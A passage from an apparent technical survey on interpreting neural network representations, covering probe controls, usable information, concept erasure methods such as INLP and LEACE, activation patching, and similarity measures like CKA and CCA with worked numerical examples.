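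Hewitt and Liang found that their probe with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems", in the company name "Environmental Systems Co.", as a plural proper noun, although the Treebank labels it singular. They suspect that this flexible probe combined two separate clues, the "-s" ending and the word's use in a name, in a way that misrepresents what ELMo encodes. Pimentel and colleagues reply that such mistakes are a reason to look for a better probe, since the flexible one was more accurate overall.

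Instead of using random labels, they propose a control function, which changes the representation and keeps the labels the same. For example, it can replace BERT's vector for a word in context with a fixed vector for that word. The gain is how much more mutual information the original representation has with the labels than the changed one does, which in this example measures how much the context adds. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) later argued that the two kinds of control are equivalent as long as the control is random, so the dispute about controls matters less than the dispute about what a probe should measure.

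Pimentel and colleagues themselves prove a limitation of using mutual information here. BERT almost certainly produces different vectors for different sentences, so in principle the sentence can be recovered from its vectors, which means they contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. The same is true of any layer that keeps all sentences distinct, including most layers with random weights. A perfect probe would therefore measure the same mutual information for all these layers, and that value would depend on the language and not on the network.

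Pimentel and colleagues' experiments confirm that real probes measure something other than the information a representation contains. With perfect probes, BERT could never do worse than fixed word vectors, because its vectors also identify the word. Yet it did no better in six of the eleven languages they tested. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with the fixed vectors, even though they trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. The information must have been in BERT's vectors, but the probes could not learn to extract it from the available data. They conclude that future work should define ease of extraction more rigorously.

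### Information for a limited reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information by how much of it a reader with limited computing power can use. Their example is an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so in Shannon's sense it carries as much information as the original text, but it carries practically none for a reader who cannot break the code.

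They first fix a family V of allowed predictors, for instance all linear probes. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average value of −log p that any member of V can achieve when predicting Y from X. H_V(Y) is the lowest that the family can achieve without seeing X. The usable information is the difference,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. A smaller family can have access to less.

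For example, the previous section showed that a linear probe cannot tell whether two activations a and b, each 0 or 1, differ. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear probe gives each answer a probability of one half, so the usable information for linear probes is 0 bits. For probes with a hidden layer, it is 1 bit. Suppose the next layer keeps a and b and also computes their product ab. A linear probe on that layer can compute a + b − 2ab, which is 1 when the activations differ and 0 when they are equal, so the usable information for linear probes rises to 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both layers. In the same sense, the deeper layers of ResNet-50 made the image class more usable to a linear probe. *Data Checklist* (2024) applies this reasoning to features in general.

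The definition removes much of the disagreement. Advocates of linear probes want to know what a linear reader could use, which matters because the next layer of a network begins by computing weighted sums, whereas Pimentel and colleagues want to know what any reader could use. These are different quantities, so neither is a flawed estimate of the other. Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate between high-dimensional variables. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a suitably limited family of readers, the error in estimating usable information typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with n examples.

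The same framework improves the comparison with a baseline such as word vectors. Subtracting the baseline's score from the representation's can hide information that only the representation provides, because each might provide one bit about the property, but a different bit. *Conditional probing* (2021) trains one probe on the baseline together with the representation, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the representation. If the first probe does better, the representation must contain usable information that the baseline lacks.

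### Choosing and reporting a probe

The right probe depends on the question. A linear probe is suited to testing whether later layers can easily read a property. Testing whether the property is present at all requires the strongest probe the data can support, with the result reported as a lower bound. Comparing layers or networks requires more than one accuracy for each. Researchers can compare codelengths or, as in *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel et al., 2020), the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity. Every report should give the probe's design, its regularisation, the number of training examples, and separate real and control scores.

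The control should match the shortcut the probe could take. Random labels for word types suit tasks about words, but Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to extend them to properties of whole sentences. Sometimes the data split provides the control, as it does for nouns in the athlete sentences.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had to control for a different shortcut. They had two language models write out their reasoning on 9,120 questions from 25 tasks. They then copied the vector at each reasoning token into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the vector by whether that answer was correct. They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the vector and tested it on new questions.

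Vectors from early in the reasoning produce correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by decoding a vector's position and predicting the success rate at that position. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe to measure this. The origin control gives all vectors at the same position one random label, much as Hewitt and Liang do for word types. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link between individual vectors and their labels.

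| Model | AUROC, real labels | Origin control | Selectivity | Within-position control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

Success rates by position lift the AUROC only slightly above chance, so they cannot explain the main result. Qwen's probe failed on the task of judging causes, which the averages don't show. It scored 0.524, with a selectivity of −0.021 against the origin control and 0.042 against the within-position control. Mehrafarin and Konstas count the 0.042 as a positive result, but the probe's AUROC varied by more than that between folds of the data.

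Neither control rules out that the probe is detecting easy questions. If most vectors from an easy question lead to the right answer, a probe can score well without distinguishing between vectors in the same chain of reasoning. Shuffling labels across questions removes the link between a question's difficulty and its labels, so the real probe can use that link but the control probe cannot. Computing the AUROC separately within each question's chain would test for this.

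## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

Even with good controls, an accurate probe shows only that a property is decodable, not that the network uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on data in which a property could not help with the task, and their probes still recovered the property.

The task was natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Ravichander and colleagues started with about 393,000 pairs and selected 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences are in the past tense. Tense never varies in this set, so it cannot help the network choose an answer. They trained one network on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of the full collection. They then fitted the same kind of probe for tense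 to both networks, using sentences in both tenses. They repeated the procedure with singular subjects and with singular objects.

The table gives the probe accuracies for one design, a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence. Chance is 50%.

| Property | Ready-made word vectors, property varies in training | Ready-made word vectors, property constant | Word vectors learned from scratch, property varies | Word vectors learned from scratch, property constant |
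|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference to the probes' accuracy. Much of that accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors, which already contain tense and number, but the probes stayed above chance without them.

The selection was imperfect because the rules for finding past-tense sentences agreed with the probing labels only 89% of the time. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial strings. They trained a network to decide whether two strings begin with the same letter, a or b, and inserted the letter c at a random later position in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it considerably better than chance. The probe did worse on smaller networks,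 although task accuracy stayed the same, so spare capacity may be one reason networks keep information the task doesn't require.

### Erasing a direction

To find out whether a network uses a property, a researcher can remove it from the representation and run the remaining layers. The simplest method is projection. If w is the direction that a linear probe reads, the edited representation is

h′ = h − w(w·h)/(w·w).

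This subtracts the part of h that lies along w. Afterwards w·h′ is 0 for every input, so the probe gives every input the same score.

For example, let h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0). Then w·h = 3 and w·w = 1, so h′ = (3, 4) − 3(1, 0) = (0, 4). If a later layer outputs only the second activation, its output is 4 before and after the edit. If it instead adds the two activations, its output changes from 7 to 4. A probe could decode the property from the first activation in both networks, but only the network that adds the activations used it.

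### Amnesic probing

One projection rarely removes everything that a linear probe could read, because a new probe can often find the property along other directions. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore used a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the step:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the representations.
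2. Project out the directions it reads, one for each class.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and continue until its accuracy is within one point of always guessing the most common class.
4. Run the rest of the network on the edited representations and compare its outputs with the originals.

They chose this over removing the information by retraining because they wanted to study the original network, BERT. They edited its last layer, from which it predicts the word at each position. In the main experiment, the input included the word itself, so BERT normally predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

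Accuracy could drop simply because any edit of this size harms the model. As one control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. As another, they restored the correct labels by attaching a learned code for the label to each edited vector and retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers with the labels restored, losing the property is enough to explain the drop.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal | After restoring the labels |
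|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of name (person, place, …) | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

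Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with importance for the task. They report a rank correlation of 8.5, evidently a percentage, with a p-value of 0.871. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but erasing them did not hurt the model's performance. Erasing grammatical relations caused the largest drop in performance, even though they had the lowest probe accuracy.

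That test is very weak with only six properties, because a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant. The drops were also larger whenever more directions were removed, so the comparison with random removal matters more than their raw size. Erasure did 44 points more damage than random removal for the 45 tags, but only 5 points more for grammatical relations. Erasing grammatical relations removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representations, and hardly any network would work after such a loss. Restoring the labels did not fully repair the damage in that case, so the projections must have removed other information too.

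The effect on individual words makes the part-of-speech result more convincing. Elazar and colleagues also hid each word and had BERT predict it from the context. Erasing the 12 tags then cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In the sentences they inspected, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final", as one would expect if it had lost information about which kind of word belonged there.

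Erasure at an earlier layer can be temporary. With the words visible, Elazar and colleagues erased information about the 12 tags at each of the first seven layers in turn, then fitted new probes to later layers. These probes came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The later layers had apparently rebuilt the property from information that a linear probe could not detect.

### Why repeated projection removes too much

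A probe's weights are a poor guide to where two classes differ, because the probe may give weight to some activations only to cancel noise in others. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the weights of their probes on reasoning tokens with the direction along which the two classes differed. The median cosine was 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

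Suppose singular sentences have the average representation (1, 1) and plural ones (−1, −1), and a probe reads only the first activation. Projecting out (1, 0) moves the averages to (0, 1) and (0, −1). A second probe can still tell singular from plural using the second activation, and projecting out that direction too sets both activations to zero. Mean projection instead projects out the difference between the class averages, which is (2, 2) here. This moves both averages to (0, 0) in one step and keeps the difference between the two activations. For instance, (3, 1) becomes (1, −1), whereas repeated projection reduces it to (0, 0).

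*LEACE* (2023), named after its method, least-squares concept erasure, proves that linear probes cannot achieve a lower loss than constant guessing if and only if all classes have the same mean. This holds for cross-entropy and all other convex losses. Equal means are enough to rule out a lower loss because, when the loss is convex, a probe's average loss over a class is at least as large as its loss at the class mean. If all the means are the same, a linear probe gives the same scores at each of them, so it cannot do better than constantly guessing those scores.

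Many edits make the means equal. LEACE chooses the one that changes the representations least, measured by average squared distance, among all edits that consist of a matrix multiplication and a constant shift. For two classes its formula reduces to

h′ = h − δ (v·(h − μ))/(v·δ), with v = Σ⁻¹δ,

where δ is the difference between the class means, μ is the overall mean, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. Both LEACE and mean projection shift each representation along δ. LEACE uses v to decide how far, and v gives less weight to directions in which the representations vary a great deal anyway.

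In a test on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the tags afterwards better than by always guessing the most common one.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that even after a perfect result by this criterion, with equal class means, some linear scores can still be informative when measured by AUROC. Suppose a component is 0 for all singular sentences and takes the values 1, 1, 1 and −3 for four plural ones. Both means are 0, so a linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns nothing. But the plural sentence has the higher value in three quarters of the singular–plural pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

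### Comparing the erasers

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with all three methods. The table shows word accuracy, which was 94.1% before any edit. Each "random" column gives the result of removing as many random directions as the method to its left removes.

| Property | INLP | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
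|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

INLP failed the control for two of the three properties, because random removal did more damage than erasing the property. In those cases it had made 779 and 765 projections, about as many as BERT has dimensions. Mean projection and LEACE needed at most 45 projections and passed every time. Restoring the labels brought accuracy to almost 97% after either method, compared with 87% for grammatical relations after INLP.

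BERT seems to use part of speech when it predicts words, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the erasure method. For the 12 tags, the drop was 32 points in the original study. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated it, the drop was 21 points with INLP, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. They call mean projection and LEACE highly comparable, although for grammatical relations the drop was 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE.

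The random control is also easy to pass when an eraser removes so few directions. Removing twelve random directions out of 768 lowered BERT's score by less than 0.2 points, so removing almost any meaningful direction would do more damage. A stricter test would remove directions along which the representations vary as much as they do along the erased ones.

*LEACE* reports that the result also depends on the eraser in larger models. The experiment erased part of speech from the input of every layer of LLaMA 7B, working through the layers in order because each edit changes what the later layers receive. This raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older eraser that also equalises the class means raised the error to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 from predicting each token by its frequency alone. Much of that damage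 must come from losing information other than part of speech.

### Copying activations from another run

Activation patching replaces information rather than removing it, as erasure does. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an activation vector from one run into the same layer of the other, and runs the remaining layers. For the athlete sentences, one could copy the vector at "like" from the run on "The athletes that the managers like" into the run on "The athlete that the managers like". If "do" then scores higher than "does", something in that vector determines the number of the verb. If the scores barely change, later layers may still be getting the number from the activations at "athlete", which the patch didn't replace.

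Patching needs no probe, and it inserts a vector that the network actually produces. But it carries over every difference between the two runs, so the inputs should differ in the property and as little else as possible. Erasure can target one property if the method finds the right directions.

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) gave language models 1,319 arithmetic word problems twice, once asking for step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought) and once for the answer alone. They then patched the direct run by copying the vector at each reasoning token into its last position. LLaMA 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems directly and 84.6% with reasoning. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch produced the correct answer, sometimes even when the written reasoning had gone wrong. They conclude that a single vector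 can contain enough information to solve a problem.

"At least one" is a lenient criterion, because with around 170 tokens per problem and patches at every other layer, each problem had well over 2,000 chances to meet it. Replacing the vectors behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length still gave the correct answer in 20.7% of cases, so some successes didn't depend on what the vector contained. A more convincing result is that a single choice of layer and relative position, used for all problems, solved 80% of them when the model had room for a long answer.

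It is less clear that these vectors contained solutions. Patches from the first quarter of the reasoning succeeded 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for patches from the last quarter. Patches also succeeded far more often when the patched model wrote out full reasoning (62.5%) than when it gave a bare answer (10.8%). A vector from the start of the reasoning can hardly contain the result of a calculation the model has not yet made. It may instead carry the instruction to reason step by step, which the direct prompt had ruled out.

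Mehrafarin and Konstas extended the method to 25 tasks. Of the vectors they copied, 17% produced the correct answer in LLaMA and 28% in Qwen. For each question, they averaged the successful vectors, subtracted half the average of the failed ones, and rotated the last vector of the direct prompt to point in the resulting direction. This rotation raised accuracy from 46% to 85% in LLaMA and from 52% to 86% in Qwen, compared with 69% and 77% when the models wrote out their reasoning. Rotating towards the average of the failed vectors instead lowered accuracy to 9% and 16%.

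The comparison with written reasoning is unfair because building each direction requires the correct answer to its question. Vectors that produced the right answer can be expected to produce it again when averaged, and the same selection explains why the failed vectors did so badly. The experiment shows that one late vector strongly influences the answer and that a suitable direction exists for most questions, but it doesn't show that the model had solved the problem internally. A possible test is to build a direction from vectors that led to one particular wrong answer. If it produced that answer just as reliably, the directions would be encoding particular answers rather than the model's solution to the problem. Averaging a direction over a whole task brought no improvement, and neither did predicting the direction from the direct prompt.

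### When erasure changes nothing

*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) tested amnesic probing on inferences that depend on two known features. For example, "I saw a dog" implies "I saw an animal", but "I didn't see a dog" does not imply "I didn't see an animal". Whether the inference holds depends on how the two nouns are related and on whether the context, here the negation, reverses the direction of the inference, so a network needs both features to do the task properly.

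Rozanova and colleagues applied INLP to the input vector of the final classifier. One version of the language model RoBERTa had an accuracy of 79.8% on the task. Erasing the relation between the nouns cut probe accuracy from 80.6% to 40.2%, but task accuracy rose by 0.06 points. Task accuracy fell by 0.09 points when they erased the context feature and rose by 0.32 points when they erased both features. When they erased the answer itself, task accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. Across five models and four kinds of label, 15 of the 20 changes in task accuracy were smaller than 2.5 points. The other five ranged from a fall of 16.5 points to a rise of 13.7.

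One possible reading is that the network doesn't use the two features and relies on other clues. Rozanova and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the features were harder to decode in models that did worse on the task. Another possible reading is that the network used the features in earlier layers, and by the last layer it has already computed the answer and no longer needs them. Neither reading can explain the result for the answer label, because the classifier must get the answer from the vector it reads.

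The remaining explanation is redundancy or incomplete erasure. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removed too few directions from a wide representation that stores the same information several times. But a linear probe should then have found the remaining copies, and its accuracy on the edited vectors fell to 40.6% while the classifier still scored 78.2%. These numbers are hard to reconcile with their description of the classifier as linear, because a linear probe with the same weights would have done equally well. The standard RoBERTa classifier has a nonlinear function between two weight matrices, so it may have used information that a linear probe could not. Alternatively, the probe may have been badly fitted, but in either case the erasure was incomplete.

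They also tried the reverse, keeping only the directions that the probes had found. Accuracy rose steeply as they added the first few directions for the answer, or for both features combined. It rose hardly faster with directions for the context feature alone than with random directions. Results with random directions varied widely, and three random directions were sometimes enough to match the accuracy of the full representation. A control based on one random draw can therefore be misleading, so researchers should repeat it many times.

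### What an intervention justifies

If erasing a property changes the output more than repeated random removals do, later layers depend on something in the erased directions, but not necessarily on the property itself. For example, a word's position in the sentence correlates with its grammatical role, so erasing the role may also remove some information about position.

The change may also occur because the edit produced a state that the network never produces itself. Suppose a network stores a singular subject as h = 2 and a plural one as h = −2, and the next layer computes

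max(0, h + 1) − 2 max(0, h) + max(0, h − 1).

The result is 0 in both cases, so the network ignores grammatical number. Erasure sets h to 0, a value that no sentence produces, and the result becomes 1. A researcher who looked only at erasure would wrongly conclude that the network uses grammatical number. Copying −2 from a plural sentence into a singular one would leave the result at 0 and avoid the mistake.

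Patching can also create unusual states, because a vector that is normal in one run may not fit the rest of another. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that one rotation towards the average successful vector raised accuracy to 80% in LLaMA and 82% in Qwen. When they applied the full rotation at every generated token, accuracy fell to 6% in both models.

An unchanged output shows at most that the layers after the edit do not need the property for these inputs, and only if two checks succeed. A stronger, nonlinear probe should also fail to find the property in the edited representation. The same procedure should change the output when it removes something the network must be using, and it failed this check with the answer label in the inference study. Even then, earlier layers may still need the property. In BERT, erasing phrase boundaries at the last layer did not harm word prediction when the words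 were visible. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words and erased the boundaries at one layer at a time, word prediction suffered most at layers 5 to 7, although the loss for phrase starts was small.

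## Computing the similarity of two representations

Probes and interventions examine one property at a time, which the researcher has to choose in advance. A similarity measure requires only two representations of the same inputs, with no labels or chosen property. The two representations can come from the same layer before and after further training.

### The calculation

1. Run the same n inputs through both networks in the same order, so that row i belongs to the same input in both matrices.
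2. Choose a layer in each network and store the activations as X, with n rows and d₁ columns, and Y, with n rows and d₂ columns. For most measures the two widths can differ.
3. Subtract from each column its average over the n inputs. This is called centring.
4. Compute the score.

Step 2 involves an extra choice for image classifiers, because each channel of a layer has a value at every position in the image. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) describes two options. When comparing two versions of the same layer, a researcher can treat every position in every image as a separate row. For 1,000 images and 16 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, this gives 1,024,000 rows and 16 columns. Positions in different layers don't correspond, so to compare different layers the researcher keeps each image as one row, with 16,384 columns. The choice matters because several measures fail when there are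 more columns than rows.

Linear CKA is one of the most widely used scores. Its formula is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Each entry of XᵀY measures how one activation in X varies together with one activation in Y. The numerator adds up the squares of these entries, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

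For example, let X hold the four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and let Y be X with its first axis stretched tenfold, which gives (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). All columns already average zero. XᵀX has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 200 and 2, and XᵀY has 20 and 2, with zeros elsewhere. Therefore

CKA = (20² + 2²) / (√(2² + 2²) × √(200² + 2²)) = 404 / (2.83 × 200.01) ≈ 0.71.

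### A comparison of two tables

Kornblith and colleagues arrived at CKA by a different route. Instead of matching activations between networks, they first measured how similar every pair of inputs is within each network, and then compared the results. The matrix XXᵀ is a table with n rows and n columns, whose entry (i, j) is the dot product of rows i and j of X. Multiplying the matching entries of two such tables and adding up the products gives the numerator of CKA, because

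Σᵢⱼ (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ (YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ = ‖XᵀY‖².

In the example, the table for X has 1 on the diagonal, −1 for each pair of opposite points, and 0 elsewhere. In the table for Y, the four entries that involve only the first two points are multiplied by 100, and the rest are the same. The products of matching entries add up to 4 × 100 + 4 × 1 = 404, as before. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is treated as one long vector.

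Two networks can therefore have a high CKA even if no column of one's representation resembles any column of the other's. For the athlete sentences, CKA is high if both networks place the same sentences close together and the same sentences far apart. With many inputs, the first formula takes less computation. In one experiment, Kornblith and colleagues compared representations of 75,804 tokens, for which each table would have had 5.7 billion entries.

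### What the measure should ignore

The example pair has a CKA of 0.71, but a score of 1 under canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older measure. Both scores are correct. They differ because the two measures have different invariances, which are changes to a representation that leave the score unchanged.

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list the main kinds of change to a representation matrix that a similarity measure may ignore: reordering the columns, rotating or reflecting the representation, multiplying the whole matrix by one number, adding a constant vector to every row, or applying any invertible linear map. They recommend a measure that ignores exactly the changes that don't matter to the question being studied. Rotation usually doesn't matter, but it does for word vectors built so that one axis runs from "dark" to "bright".

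Linear CKA does not change when either representation is rotated, reflected, shifted by a constant or scaled uniformly. CCA also does not change when individual axes are stretched. Any invertible linear map is a rotation or reflection, followed by stretches along the axes and another rotation or reflection, so CCA does not change under any such map.

Raghu and colleagues wanted a measure with this wider invariance because the next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues reply that stretching the activations along an axis changes what the later layers learn, since gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Rotating the activations makes no difference under plain gradient descent if the random starting weights favour no direction, though this does not strictly hold for Adam. Kornblith and colleagues also found that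 networks trained from different random starting weights have similar directions of largest variance. CCA cannot detect this similarity because it ignores how much the activations vary along each direction.

Stretching can greatly reduce CKA. If X has d uncorrelated activations with equal variance, stretching one of them further and further lowers the CKA between the original and the stretched version towards 1/√d. With two activations this limit is 0.707, which the example pair has almost reached. With 512 activations it is 0.04, although the next layer could undo the stretch with one change to its weights. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) similarly proves that the CKA between networks that compute the same function can come arbitrarily close to zero.

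### Invariance as a choice of probe

A linear probe without regularisation can decode the same properties from X and Y in the example, because it can give the stretched axis a weight ten times smaller. Regularisation removes this equivalence, and Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that this accounts for the difference between CCA and CKA. They consider fitting a linear readout (a probe that predicts a number for each input) to each representation. The agreement between the two readouts, averaged over all possible targets and normalised, is a CCA score if the readouts are ordinary least-squares fits, and linear CKA if the fitting instead penalises only large weights.

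An unregularised readout from either representation can perfectly predict a property that is 1 for the first and third points and −1 for the second and fourth. With the weight penalty, the predictions from X are proportional to (1, −1, 1, −1), but those from Y are proportional to (100, −100, 1, −1), because a small weight on the stretched axis has a large effect. The cosine between the two sets of predictions is 0.71, the same as the CKA.

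*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same connection using Xu and colleagues' definition of usable information, which depends on a family of allowed predictors. A similarity measure's invariances implicitly select such a family. CCA therefore suits questions about what a later layer could compute with suitable weights, and CKA suits those about which differences between inputs dominate the representation.

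### CCA and its variants

CCA finds the weights a and b that maximize the correlation between Xa and Yb. It then finds a second pair whose outputs are uncorrelated with the first pair's, and continues until there are as many pairs as the narrower representation has dimensions. The score is the average of the resulting correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, …, or the average of their squares. In the example, each axis of X correlates perfectly with the matching axis of Y, so both correlations are 1.

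CCA and CKA have nearly the same formula. Let uᵢ be the principal directions of XXᵀ and λᵢ the amount of variation along each one, and let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y. Then

CCA (average square) = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / d₁, and

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) √(Σⱼ μⱼ²)),

where d₁ is the smaller width. CCA gives a direction with hardly any variation as much influence as the largest one, so a few directions of noise can change the score considerably.

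Two variants try to prevent this. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) keeps only the largest directions in each representation, enough to account for 99% of the variance, and applies CCA to those. Raghu and colleagues had some evidence that the other directions matter little. In a layer with 512 activations, the first 25 SVCCA directions gave nearly the same classification accuracy as the whole layer. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction but weights each correlation by how much of X its direction accounts for, so swapping X and Y can change the score.

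The example shows a risk of the 99% rule. The first axis of Y accounts for 200/202, or 99.01%, of Y's variance, so SVCCA drops the second axis. The score is 1, and it would be 1 even if the second axis were unrelated to X.

### Rotations, distances and neighbours

Procrustes distance is the distance that remains between the matching rows of X and Y after rotating or reflecting one matrix to fit the other as closely as possible. If the widths differ, adding columns of zeros to the narrower matrix makes them equal. Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees similar readouts on average. Readouts can also be similar on average when the Procrustes distance is large, if the two tables of dot products differ slightly in many directions at once, so Procrustes distance is the stricter measure.

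Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, also compares two n × n tables, but its tables contain distances between inputs. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) uses a version whose score is the rank correlation between the two tables, which depends only on the order of the distances from smallest to largest.

Descriptions of RSA differ on whether it ignores rotations. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) write in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* that it does, while Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) write in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that it is sensitive to them. The answer depends on which distance RSA uses. A rotation leaves straight-line distances unchanged, but it can change the distance Wu and colleagues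 use, which is 1 minus the correlation between two rows. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (1, 2) have a correlation of −1, but after a quarter turn they become (0, −1) and (2, −1), which have a correlation of +1.

Nearest-neighbour measures depend only on which inputs lie closest to each other. One version is the average overlap between each input's k nearest neighbours in X and its k nearest neighbours in Y. Lu and colleagues define mutual neighbours differently, by looking for the neighbours of a row of X among the rows of Y, which makes sense only if both representations share one space. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes CKNNA, a hybrid that uses the CKA formula but counts only pairs of inputs that are mutual neighbours in both representations.

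The last column of the table gives each measure's score for the stretched pair. The Procrustes entry is a similarity, computed after scaling both matrices to the same norm. RSA uses straight-line distances, and the neighbour measure uses k = 2.

| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores | Stretched pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | The best-correlated directions, all weighted equally | Every invertible linear map | 1 |
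| SVCCA | The best-correlated directions among the largest ones | Small directions, and any linear map that leaves the selection unchanged | 1 |
| PWCCA | The best-correlated directions, weighted by their share of X | Overall scale | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Tables of dot products between inputs | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | 0.71 |
| Procrustes | Positions of the inputs after the best rotation | Rotation, reflection and, after normalising, overall scale | 0.77 |
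| RSA | The order of the distances between inputs | Rotation, reflection, overall scale, any change that keeps the order | 0 |
| Nearest neighbours | Which inputs are closest to each other | Everything that leaves the neighbours the same | 0.75 |

The RSA score is 0 and the CKA is 0.71, although both measures compare tables of inputs. In X, the two pairs of opposite points are the farthest apart. In Y, one of these pairs is still the farthest apart but the other is the closest together, so their effects on the rank correlation cancel. The stretch also increases the distance between perpendicular points from 1.4 to 10 but leaves their dot product at 0, so it affects CKA less. The same two matrices can therefore look identical, fairly similar or unrelated, so a report of a similarity score has to name the measure and its settings.

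### Relationships that linear measures miss

Suppose one network represents three inputs by the single numbers −1, 0 and 1, and another represents them by 1, −2 and 1. The first representation determines the second, because each number x in the first corresponds to 3x² − 2 in the second. But XᵀY is −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, so linear CKA and CCA are both 0, and a linear probe on the first representation could not predict the second. A score of 0 from these measures means that the representations have no linear relationship, not that they are independent.

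Kernel CKA can detect some nonlinear relationships. It replaces the dot products in the tables with another measure of similarity, called a kernel. For two tables K and L,

CKA(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) tr(LHLH)),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ is the matrix that does the centring, with 1 a column of n ones. With K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, this is linear CKA again. A common alternative is the RBF kernel, exp(−distance²/2σ²), which is close to 1 for inputs that are near each other and close to 0 for inputs that are far apart. The width σ determines what counts as near, and Kornblith and colleagues set it to a fraction of the median distance between inputs. With σ at 0.8 times the median, the score for the three inputs rises from 0 to 0.39, although the exact value means little with so few inputs. They found that the RBF and linear kernels gave similar results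 in most of their experiments, so they used the linear one by default.

### When a layer is as wide as the dataset

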